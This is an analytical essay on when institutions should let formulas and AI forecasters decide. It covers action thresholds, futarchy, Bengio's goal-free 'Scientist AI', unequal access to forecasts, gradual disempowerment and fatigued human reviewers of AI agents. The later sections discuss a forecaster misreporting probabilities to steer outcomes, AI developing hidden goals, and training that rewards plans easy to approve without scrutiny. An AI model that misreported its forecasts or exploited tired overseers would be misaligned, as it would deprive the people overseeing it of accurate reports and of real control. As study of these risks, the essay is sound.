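An institution still has to check the record of the particular tool it plans to use. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, has more than 130 undisclosed variables but predicts reoffending no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which ordinary people had matched an algorithm, and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people in the three other datasets the researchers examined. The gap was especially wide when people did not find out immediately whether each answer was right. Judges are closer to that situation, because a defendant they release may not commit a crime until months later.

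### Who pays for a worse decision

Dawes thought that institutions treat people unfairly when they use the less accurate method, which he called "cheating the people we serve." He once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview, and ask how it could possibly tell what she was like. Dawes wrote that it couldn't, and that an interview would not have helped. Her grades summed up several years of work, and he knew of no evidence that a half-hour conversation does better.

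Real people lose out, even if no one notices them. When a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away an applicant with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. In the bail case, those who lose out include the low-risk defendant who sits in jail and the person attacked by a high-risk defendant whom a judge released. People who lose out in these ways rarely learn that a better decision would have spared them, so they don't complain as the young woman did.

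Grove and Meehl argue that an expert who sticks with a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient to serve the expert's own feelings. A doctor can choose penicillin because studies favour it and still be kind to the patient.

That is a good reply to the complaint that formulas are cold, but a weaker one to Danaher, who thinks people are owed decisions they can understand and challenge. Simple formulas also do quite well by his standard, because a rejected applicant can check a sum of three numbers but not a committee's impression of her. A model with 130 secret variables lacks that advantage. The moral argument also depends on how much more accurate the formula is. Where the expert and the formula tie, as in 64 of the 136 studies, keeping the expert doesn't deprive anyone of a more accurate decision.

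### When to overrule the formula

Grove and Meehl back up Meehl's warning that experts see too many broken legs with an arithmetical argument. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements can separate them. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If they disagree in a fraction *d* of all cases, and the expert is right in a fraction *q* of those, then

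expert's accuracy − formula's accuracy = *d*(2*q* − 1)

For example, if an expert and a formula disagree in 20 cases out of 100 and the expert is right in 8 of them, the formula gets four more cases right overall. An expert who was usually right to depart from the formula would beat it, but the studies rarely find such experts.

This shows that experts' disagreements with the formula don't improve accuracy overall. Many arise only because the expert weighed the same facts inconsistently, and those errors could hide a smaller number of excellent exceptions. Grove and Meehl accept this, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the errors from the exceptions. They tentatively advised overruling the formula only in clear-cut cases. A broken leg is clear-cut because anyone can verify it and everyone agrees on what follows from it. By that standard, a gap in the flood wall would justify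 overruling the formula, but an officer's feeling that tonight's storm is unusual would not.

The formula above also counts every mistake equally. An officer who closed the barrier unnecessarily nine times and prevented one disaster would have been wrong in nine of ten disagreements, but the town might still be grateful. A supporter of the machine could reply that the authority should instead lower the threshold at which the system acts, which would make it equally cautious every night.

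### Strategic questions in 2026

People had to find the facts for the formulas of the 1970s, but AI forecasters now do much of that work. In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* how he asked a system from the company FutureSearch for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%.

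Alexander thought that the best systems and the best people were then too close to tell apart. If the systems keep improving, he expects "savvy institutions" to cede some strategic thinking to them. Businesses would ask how much money a new product line would make before deciding to start it, and political consultants would ask how an advertisement would change a candidate's chances. People still make the final decision in these examples. But he expects investors to ask the same questions, and a board may find it hard to go against a forecast that its investors have all seen. The board would then keep its formal authority but lose some effective control.

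The older argument from consistency doesn't fully apply to these systems. Alexander asked both systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave a 1% chance and the other 2.2%, more than twice as high. The case for following such systems therefore rests on their record, which comes mostly from questions that resolve soon, such as who will win an election.

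Alexander did not accept the treaty forecasts. His movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's failure to trust them. He may be right, since there is less evidence about their accuracy on long-term or very strange events, and AI specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. He could also have accepted the 1% forecast and kept supporting the treaty. A small chance of a very valuable treaty may be worth a lot of effort, and the forecast doesn't measure the treaty's value.

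A forecast of what will happen if someone acts can also mislead the person deciding whether to act. Alexander imagines a party asking whether a socialist candidate would win if nominated. The system might give a high probability because parties tend to nominate socialists during economic crises, when voters are already angry with the government. The forecast would be sound but a poor guide to the decision, because nominating a socialist would not create the crisis. After reading a draft of his essay, FutureSearch added a feature for forecasting the effect of the choice itself, but no one can reliably score it, because the party never sees how its other candidate would have done. The bail researchers had the same problem with jailed defendants and could partly solve it by using many similar cases, but a party choosing a presidential candidate has only one case.

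### Where the view is strong and where it is weak

A better record is a reason to let a machine decide only if people agree on what counts as success. Denver had a dispute over this in 1974, when its police department wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping people from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Dawes describes how the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman got the policymakers to name what mattered to them: stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones and found a bullet that stopped people better and injured them less than the one in use. The city council accepted it.

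This was a success for formulas, but equal weights were not neutral. Injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave avoiding harm about twice the weight of stopping power. That choice did little harm in Denver because one bullet was better than the old one on every count. When every option is worse in some way, the result depends on the weights, and a good record of prediction doesn't show what they should be.

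The view also holds only if someone can observe the outcomes and the future resembles the past. Grove and Meehl reply to the second point that experts learned from the past too, so a changing world can make their judgments wrong as well as the formula's predictions. They recommend rechecking a formula every few years, or sooner after a major change such as a new law. That works if mistakes show up quickly and are tolerable, but it doesn't help with a decision that an institution makes only once.

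| Decision | Is there an agreed measure of success? | Do outcomes come back? | Case for letting the machine decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a flood barrier in an ordinary storm | Yes, once the council has set the threshold | Yes, within a day or so | Strong |
| Pricing routine insurance | Mostly | Yes, over many policies | Strong |
| Deciding on bail | Partly, since judges may also care about the type of crime or racial inequities | Only for people released | Fairly strong for ranking risks, weak for how much risk justifies jail |
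| Admitting graduate students | For grades, but not for a good career | Slowly, and only for those admitted | Moderate |
| Pursuing a treaty or choosing a candidate | Often disputed | Once, and never for the option not taken | Weak |

Flood barriers are well suited to machine decisions partly because the river rises or stays low whether or not the gates close, so the authority can check every forecast against what happened. The case for letting the machine decide is weaker for a flood larger than any in its data. The officers will probably never have seen such a flood either, so their record can't settle who should decide.

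## The case for machines that predict and people who set the aims

In the Denver dispute over police bullets, ballistics experts could rate how badly each bullet would injure people, but they had no special authority on how much injury the city should accept. Some economists would divide almost every decision the same way. A machine estimates what will happen, people decide how good or bad each outcome would be, and the recommended action follows from the two. On this view, people don't need a veto over each decision, and an excellent forecasting record is no reason to let a machine set the aims.

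### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that recent advances in AI have mainly made prediction cheaper. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, which includes recognising a face as well as forecasting the weather. They define judgement as working out the payoff from each action in each situation that could arise. Textbook decision theory takes those payoffs as given, but the economists point out that somebody has to work them out, which takes time and effort.

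Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The choice would be easy if the bank were certain whether the payment was genuine. When it is unsure, it needs to know how much it loses by refusing a genuine payment and how much by approving a fraudulent one. If a wrong refusal costs $20 in fees and goodwill, and a fraud costs $480, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 4% chance of being fraudulent. If annoyed customers tend to close their accounts, so that a wrong refusal costs $120, the threshold rises to 20%. The bank can't learn which cost is right from a model of fraud, but it might from a model of customers, because whether they leave is a matter of fact. Some of what the economists call judgement is therefore prediction about later consequences, and only deciding how much those consequences matter is purely about aims.

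Prediction and judgement usually make each other more valuable. Without a forecast, a council would have to think through every flood that might come, and most of that thought would be wasted. With a good forecast, it can concentrate on the flood that is likely. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, add that better prediction changes which kind of judgement is worth having. A firm that can't predict demand for a new product will normally not launch it, so only discovering a hidden opportunity could change its mind. If its forecaster expects strong demand, the firm will normally launch, and it then benefits from spotting hidden costs, such as the product offending its biggest customer. On this account, people who work with a good forecaster should spend more of their time looking for reasons not to act.

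There is some evidence that prediction and judgement are separate skills in real jobs. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, discuss a study of call-centre staff in which an AI tool made novices and low-skilled workers 34% more productive but had little effect on experienced ones. They think the experienced staff had mainly been better at predicting which reply would work, and the tool could now do that for everyone. They expect AI to widen the gap between workers where the best people stand out for their judgement instead, though the call-centre study can't show that.

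### The action threshold

The simplest case has one forecast and one possible action. Let *p* be the probability of a flood, *C* the cost of protecting the town, and *L* the loss that protection would prevent if the flood came. Protection costs *C* whether or not the river rises. Doing nothing costs *L* if it rises and nothing if it doesn't, which is *p·L* on average. Acting therefore pays when *C* is less than *p·L*, or

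*p* > *C*/*L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold. Suppose the river authority could evacuate the town at a cost of 2 million and prevent a loss of 20 million. The threshold is 10%, so tonight's 12% forecast justifies evacuating, which would prevent 2.4 million in losses on average, more than it costs. Now suppose someone points out that evacuating would also shut the town's factory for two days, raising the cost to 3 million. The threshold rises to 15%, and the same forecast no longer justifies evacuating, even though the river, the gauges and the model haven't changed.

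Both numbers depend on value judgments. An evacuation doesn't protect houses, so the loss it prevents is mostly deaths and injuries. The 20 million might represent four lives valued at 5 million each. If each life were valued at 3 million, the loss would be 12 million and the threshold would rise to about 17%. The rule also assumes that the authority cares only about the average result over many nights. A town that could never recover from a bad flood might reasonably evacuate at a lower probability.

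A system that displays only "evacuate" or "stay" applies a threshold, even if nobody wrote one down. Suppose it switches to "evacuate" when the probability of a flood reaches 8%. If evacuating costs 2 million, that threshold makes sense only if the loss it would prevent is valued at 25 million. Perhaps the engineers picked 8% because it gave a good balance of missed floods and false alarms in testing, and never discussed what a life was worth. In a neural network trained on past evacuations, the threshold may not appear anywhere in the code, but a tester can find it by raising the flood probability in the input until the output changes.

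### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The economist Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposes "futarchy", a form of government built on this division. Elected representatives define how national welfare is measured and oversee the measurement after the fact. Speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect welfare. When market prices clearly indicate that a proposal would raise welfare, it becomes law without a vote.

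Hanson uses bets that lapse if a condition isn't met, which lets a market price something that may never happen. Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 1 and someone proposes a national flood-insurance scheme. Traders in two markets exchange an asset that will pay the welfare figure in dollars. Trades in the first market are void unless the scheme goes ahead, and trades in the second are void if it does. If the asset costs 62 cents in the first market and 60 cents in the second, traders expect the scheme to raise welfare from 0.60 to 0.62. Traders who spot a mistake in either price can make money by correcting it. The design doesn't require human traders, so AI forecasters could do some or all of the betting.

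Hanson's evidence is that betting markets have done well against other forecasters. For example, they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. But those were ordinary forecasts, and a comparison between two conditional forecasts is harder to trust. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson describes the system as untried.

The representatives could argue about how much the welfare measure should favour equality. One of Hanson's versions adds up the square roots of groups' incomes. If two regions have incomes of 100 and 400, the total is 10 + 20 = 30. If they have 250 each, it is about 31.6, so the measure favours the equal split even though total income is the same. Representatives would also have to decide how much foreigners and animals count. Hanson floats a weight of 10% for any person anywhere and 50% for allies and likely immigrants.

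He thinks central banks would be good candidates for a trial, because experts mostly agree on what they want from monetary policy and disagree about how to get it. Three markets would estimate the results of raising, lowering or holding interest rates. In his example, the score for each quarter is growth minus unemployment minus inflation, with a penalty for sudden changes. This formula gives a percentage point of unemployment the same weight as a point of inflation, though people who lose their jobs might think unemployment should count for more.

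Hanson suggests that if values change more slowly than beliefs about policy, and need less expertise, the elected part of government could be slower and less expert than it is today. Another economist, Tyler Cowen, doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily.

### Values that come in before the forecast

Even when a council sets the threshold itself, other people may have made some of its choices. Suppose the authority has gauges near the expensive houses by the river and none near the caravan park upstream. The model will provide little information about floods at the caravan park, and no choice of threshold will help the people who live there. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the choice of which measures to base a decision on, although they consider it important.

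The choice of which risks to search for also shapes the results. A welfare agency's records could reveal both people who claim benefits they aren't entitled to and people who have never claimed benefits they are entitled to. If the agency looks only for the first group, it will get accurate guidance about fraud but none about hardship.

The list of options can matter more than the threshold. The evacuation calculation compared moving everyone with moving no one. Suppose the authority could instead move only the residents of a care home, at a cost of 200,000, preventing a loss of 8 million. The threshold for that plan is 2.5%. With tonight's 12% forecast, it saves a net 760,000 on average. Evacuating everyone saves a net 400,000 if it costs 2 million, and loses 600,000 if it costs 3 million. The care-home plan is the best of the three in either case, but a system that can choose only between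 evacuating everyone and evacuating no one will never recommend it.

### Learning what an outcome is worth

People also have trouble saying in advance how much they will mind an outcome. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) model this in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, where a decision-maker can learn a payoff only by experiencing the situation. The river authority might price an evacuation at 2 million, but it would learn how much the closed factory matters and how badly the move affects frail residents only by ordering one.

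The division of labour can still work despite this, because the council can revise the threshold after each evacuation. But the people who set the aims then need to know how decisions turned out in more detail than a count of floods and false alarms. A council that set the threshold years ago and never reviewed it has little more than formal authority over the aims.

Another response is to have markets forecast whether people will later approve of a decision. Hanson discusses this rival design, by the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*. Representatives would no longer have to define a welfare measure in advance. However, the market would now be predicting human judgement as well as facts, which blurs the distinction futarchy was meant to draw between the two.

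### Machines that learn the valuations

Machines can also learn judgements. Agrawal and colleagues note that when a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data, and after enough interventions the machine may be able to predict the next one. Suppose the flood officers have evacuated whenever the forecast reached 9% and stayed whenever it was 6% or lower. Their threshold lies between those figures, so they have treated the prevented loss as worth about 11 to 17 times the cost of evacuating. A system could adopt that ratio and decide without asking them.

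The economists see three limits to this. Some events are too rare to learn from, some of the data is unavailable for privacy reasons, and workers may sabotage the training of a machine that will replace them. Another problem is that a record of what the officers did, including on nights when they were tired or afraid of blame, doesn't show that they were right. The town also never voted for their threshold.

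Overload can shift effective control from people to a machine, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. The economists add that it can be rational for people to let this happen, even in some cases they would have decided better themselves, so that they can concentrate on the cases where their judgement matters most. Agrawal and colleagues guess that people would end up with cases that are neither common nor very rare. In common situations, someone already knows the best action and can program it. In the rarest, nobody can do better than a default rule, which a machine can also follow. The river authority's officers might therefore handle a moderate flood on the day of the town's festival, while the machine handles ordinary storms and a once-in-a-century flood.

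AI may also move judgement from one group of people to another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather the local knowledge that good decisions require, so the person on the spot should decide. AI weakens that argument by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Let *λ* be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and *α* the share of that value, without the multiplier, that the manager could achieve alone. Once headquarters can hold the local knowledge, central ownership is more efficient whenever

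*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If *α* is 0.2, for example, central ownership produces more economic output if coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%. That doesn't settle who ought to choose a town's aims. But a national agency that had learned fifty towns' thresholds from their records could start setting them all itself. People would still set the aims, but they might live far from the river.

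### Putting the values on show

Defenders of the division can accept most of these points. They don't need forecasts to be free of values. They need people to be able to see where the values come in and to change them. One way is to publish the threshold and the two numbers behind it. Another is to show the recommendation under several valuations:

| Cost of evacuating | Loss prevented | Threshold | Advice at 12% |
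|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20 million | 10% | Go |
| 3 million | 20 million | 15% | Stay |
| 2 million | 12 million | About 17% | Stay |
| 3 million | 40 million | 7.5% | Go |

Such a table also shows when the disagreement matters. At 5% the answer in every row is to stay, and at 40% it is to go, so residents who disagree about the value of a life or a day's work would still agree on what to do. They have to settle the argument only for forecasts between 7.5% and about 17%. It would be better to do that in the summer, because four conflicting answers are not much more useful than none to a duty officer who has to decide at two in the morning.

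Publishing a threshold works less well when the risk comes from people who can adapt to it. The authority's threshold doesn't affect the river, but a tax office that announces how suspicious a return must be before it orders an audit tells evaders how much they can hide. A published threshold also won't reveal that a gauge or an option is missing. To find such gaps, outsiders must be able to ask their own questions and propose their own plans. Hanson's design has an official process for proposing policies that the market would assess, perhaps with a fee for each proposal, which would favour those who can afford it.

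### An AI that only advises

All this assumes that the forecaster reports its probabilities honestly. A forecaster with aims of its own could misreport them to get the outcome it wanted. If it reported 8% tonight instead of 12%, for example, the town would stay at home. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, worries that today's AI systems could develop such aims, because developers train them to imitate people, who have goals, and then reward them for answers that users like. He proposes a "Scientist AI" that pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, describes a question-answering system that only computes the probabilities of different answers.

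*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design. The training data separate facts from claims. If a contractor claims on its website that the flood wall is sound, the data record that the contractor said so, and the predictor must estimate whether it is true. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers. The predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and events that follow its answers can enter only a later training run, as ordinary observations. The predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

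Separate code has the predictor estimate how much an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the rise is too large. It measures the rise in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the risk is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a system with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. The limit is another action threshold, and somebody has to choose both the number and the list of harms.

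The safety argument is that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most *K·R*. Possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *K* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *K* a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers or very large errors, and that *K* is small because nothing in the training favours such errors. These reasons are plausible, but the bound is only as reliable as the estimates of *R* and *K*.

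According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build such a system, and the work was still under way in November 2026. The design sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but includes no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

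LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the system it checks, which makes it unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system. One answer is that many institutions want a system that carries out long tasks, which a predictor doesn't do.

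The more basic objection is that advice changes what people do, even if the adviser has no aims of its own. Suppose a system that everyone trusts publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If the published figure is 2%, depositors leave their money in the bank and it nearly always survives, but if the figure is 90%, they withdraw their money and it nearly always fails. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone is no basis for choosing between them, even though the choice determines what happens to the bank.

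Bengio and colleagues accept that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. In their design, the code around the predictor would choose among such forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as picking the safer one. That answers the worry that the predictor would steer events in secret, but someone still has to write the criteria. Publishing the 2% forecast looks like the obvious choice unless the bank is badly run and a regulator thinks it ought to fail. If the system belongs to a company that also trades bank shares, that company may write the criteria.

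## The case that ownership and competition decide who is in control

The flood town is an unusually easy case, because the authority runs its own forecasting system and no other town gains if this one floods. More often, a company owns the system and sells its guidance to customers who compete with one another. Some people therefore think that "humans or machines" hides two harder questions. One is which humans are in control, which depends partly on who owns the system. The other is how long they can stay in control, because competition may push organisations to hand over decisions that their managers would rather keep.

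### Prediction as a means of power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in her book *Prophecy* that prediction and power have always gone together. The Kirkus review of the book quotes her as writing that predictions are "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast about the book, she compares AI companies to ancient oracles and medieval astrologers. People consult prophets because uncertainty makes them anxious, and the prophet describes a future that suits his or her own interests. Those who believe the prophet start working towards that future and give up some of their ability to choose their own.

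Her clearest example is hiring. An algorithm rates an applicant as unemployable, and one company rejects him. Other companies use much the same algorithm or training data, so they reject him too. He doesn't get a job, and the first company can then count the rating as correct, even if he would have been good at the work.

An applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere depends partly on how many employers share a system. Suppose each of 20 firms has an 80% chance of rejecting a certain applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them reject him is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they all follow one system that always gives the same answer, the chance is 80%. Anyone the system misjudges then has no alternative, as would happen if every court used the same formula. Real employers fall somewhere between these two extremes, and Véliz's example doesn't show where.

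Véliz's claim that nobody can know the future is a weaker part of her case. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) questions her related claim that statements about the future are not factual, since two plus two will presumably still be four tomorrow. More practically, a forecaster who gives a 12% chance of a flood isn't claiming to know the future, and the forecast doesn't affect the river. Her argument is strongest for predictions about people, especially when whoever makes the prediction gains if it comes true.

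### Who buys the forecasts

Buyers of forecasts can gain power too. Forethought fears that those who can afford the best forecasts could use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else, and become even richer.

Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers so far. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, explains that these funds can move fast when they think a forecast will make money. His co-founder used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American site where people bet on events. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate such sites soon, leaving little profit for ordinary users.

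Mantic, a London company whose system beat every human in a forecasting tournament in the summer of 2026, has customers who trade on its forecasts. It gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and it has worked for the British government, though The Straits Times doesn't say on what. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) quotes a Mantic investor as saying some companies and government agencies have already integrated its AI. Mantic declined to name its customers. Nearly all of this comes from people who sell forecasts or invest in companies that do, and they have reason to make demand look strong.

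Unequal access matters most when people use forecasts against each other. Early in the tournament, Mantic gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30%. He won. If 40% was the right probability, someone who paid 30 cents for a contract worth $1 if he won would gain 10 cents on average, and the seller would lose 10 cents. The forecast would be valuable to the buyer only because the seller didn't have it or didn't believe it. A flood warning, by contrast, is just as useful to one town if the next town has it too. The company that buys forecasts of regulation is more like the contract buyer, since it could start lobbying before smaller rivals or the public know that a rule is likely.

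Trading does spread some of the benefit. As funds buy the contract, its price rises towards 40 cents, and anyone can see the price for free. A forecast that a company uses only for its own planning doesn't become public this way.

La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance, les entreprises* reports that these products will be limited to professional customers for now because they are too expensive for individuals. This seems to conflict with the $8 forecast Scott Alexander described, but that price covers only one question. Updating forecasts on 10,000 questions every day at that price would cost $80,000 a day, which a large fund might pay but a town council could not.

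The forecasting companies in turn depend on others. Mantic, for example, adapts models built by larger AI developers for forecasting. A customer who chooses between several forecasters may therefore still be relying on one or two developers, who could raise their prices or start selling forecasts themselves.

### Why organisations delegate when their rivals do

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tries to take it. Companies and governments would hand over one task after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, and those that held back would lose out to those that didn't.

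A simple example shows how this could happen against everyone's wishes. Two insurers use machines to propose prices, and both have staff who review them. Review catches mistakes that would cost each firm 3 million a year, but it takes a day. A firm that dropped review could quote instantly and take customers worth 5 million from a rival that kept it. The table shows how one insurer would do, compared with how it does when both keep review:

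| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer keeps review** | 0 | Loses 5 million |
| **Insurer drops review** | Gains 2 million | Loses 3 million |

The insurer is better off dropping review whatever the rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both drop it and end up 3 million worse off than if both had kept it. This can happen even if neither board believes that the machine sets better prices on its own.

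Competition doesn't always favour delegation, though. Both firms would keep their reviewers if instant quotes won customers worth only 2 million, or if courts made the firms pay for more of the harm, so that mistakes cost them 6 million. Kulveit and colleagues expect that competition will increasingly favour delegation, because AI systems will make better and faster decisions about matters such as investment and supply chains. In the example, better machines would leave reviewers fewer mistakes to catch, and faster ones would win more customers.

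They expect states to face similar pressure from military and economic rivals. The river authority faces much less, since no competitor will take its river if it spends ten minutes checking a forecast. But it could still lose the people who know how to check. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once a task looks likely to be automated, employers and workers have less reason to invest in the skill, so skilled people can become scarce before the machine is ready to replace them.

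### What happens when institutions need people less

Delegation by itself need not be a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues get from there to a permanent loss of human control in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
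3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. If enough systems drift in this way, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet even basic needs.

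The argument depends most on its third step. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives rulers a reason to educate them and listen to them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by taxes from AI companies and protected by automated security forces could ignore its citizens at less risk. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was, leaving voters and politicians with formal authority but without effective control.

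Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and is still a democracy, so institutions built while rulers need their citizens can survive after that need ends. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, adds that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

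People might also stay rich for a long time, through shares in AI companies or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but they think government payments could make the political problem worse. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to worry about what they think, and that pressure is reversed when citizens depend on the government for income.

### How overseeing wears down the overseer

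*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that human supervision of AI agents, one obvious safeguard, erodes the abilities it requires. An agent works through many steps and repeatedly asks its user for approval. The user gets tired of these requests and stops reading them closely. She also stops doing the work herself, so her skills fade and the next mistake is harder to spot. Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983: the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case when she has to step in.

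Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals can affect how developers train the next system. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their models. Suppose a tired reviewer approves 95% of short, confident plans and 80% of plans that mention a doubt. A developer who treats approval as success will reward the confident plans, including those that should have mentioned a doubt. Even if no one intends it, the next system then produces plans that are easier to approve without thinking, and its reviewers get even less practice at noticing problems.

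They present the whole loop as a possibility, and the evidence so far covers only parts of it. For example, experienced programmers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other evidence comes from people's own reports of losing concentration. Developers could also break the training link in the loop by checking a sample of approvals before using them to train models.

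The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice, and having reviewers regularly do the work without AI. They admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. The remedies also take time, and in the insurance example delays lose customers. A firm that can barely afford to keep its reviewers is unlikely to pay for them to practise.

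### The case that institutions will adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. An invention must first become a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage takes time and gives someone a chance to influence the result.

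Their later guide, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, points out that people don't necessarily use a capability once it is available. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Doctors have adopted AI for tasks such as transcribing notes, but malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from handing over diagnosis. As in the insurance example, the cost of mistakes matters, and these rules raise it enough that review continues.

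The later adoption of thinking models supports the other side. People were slow to adopt these models while they had to select them, but use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, along with five other theses from the essay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether institutions will stop needing people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects most human work to become specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. If he is right, the third step of the disempowerment argument fails, because institutions would still depend on human thought. This is less reassuring if Mitchell and colleagues are right that supervising machines makes people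 worse at supervising them. People's skill at specifying tasks might decline less, since it requires them to keep thinking about what they want.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and Mantic's tournament result counts against this. Their view of institutions doesn't depend on that prediction, since they expect slow change even if AI's abilities improve quickly.

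### Fast buyers and slow institutions

Organisations' behaviour in 2026 gives each side some support. Hedge funds moved quickly because a fund can buy a forecast, act on it and count the profit without waiting for anyone else to change. That is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. Public bodies have been more cautious. Dublin's flood model is a pilot, and experienced staff still review every alert. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* lists AI tools that the British government has built, including a meeting transcriber and Consult, which sorts the public's responses to consultations. These tools leave the decisions to people, although whoever designs the sorting has some influence over what ministers hear.

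The UK government isn't sure how fast AI will progress. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that officials are preparing for scenarios ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off.

Even very slow adoption wouldn't refute a theory of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues say the early stages could be prosperous, with people still nominally making the decisions, which is also roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A better test than the speed of adoption is whether organisations could still manage without the machine, and whether they still depend on the people who supervise it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Counts of customers or users don't show this, because two towns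 could have used the same flood model for ten years while only one still has officers who can forecast a flood from the gauges.

### Broad access, competing systems and agreed limits

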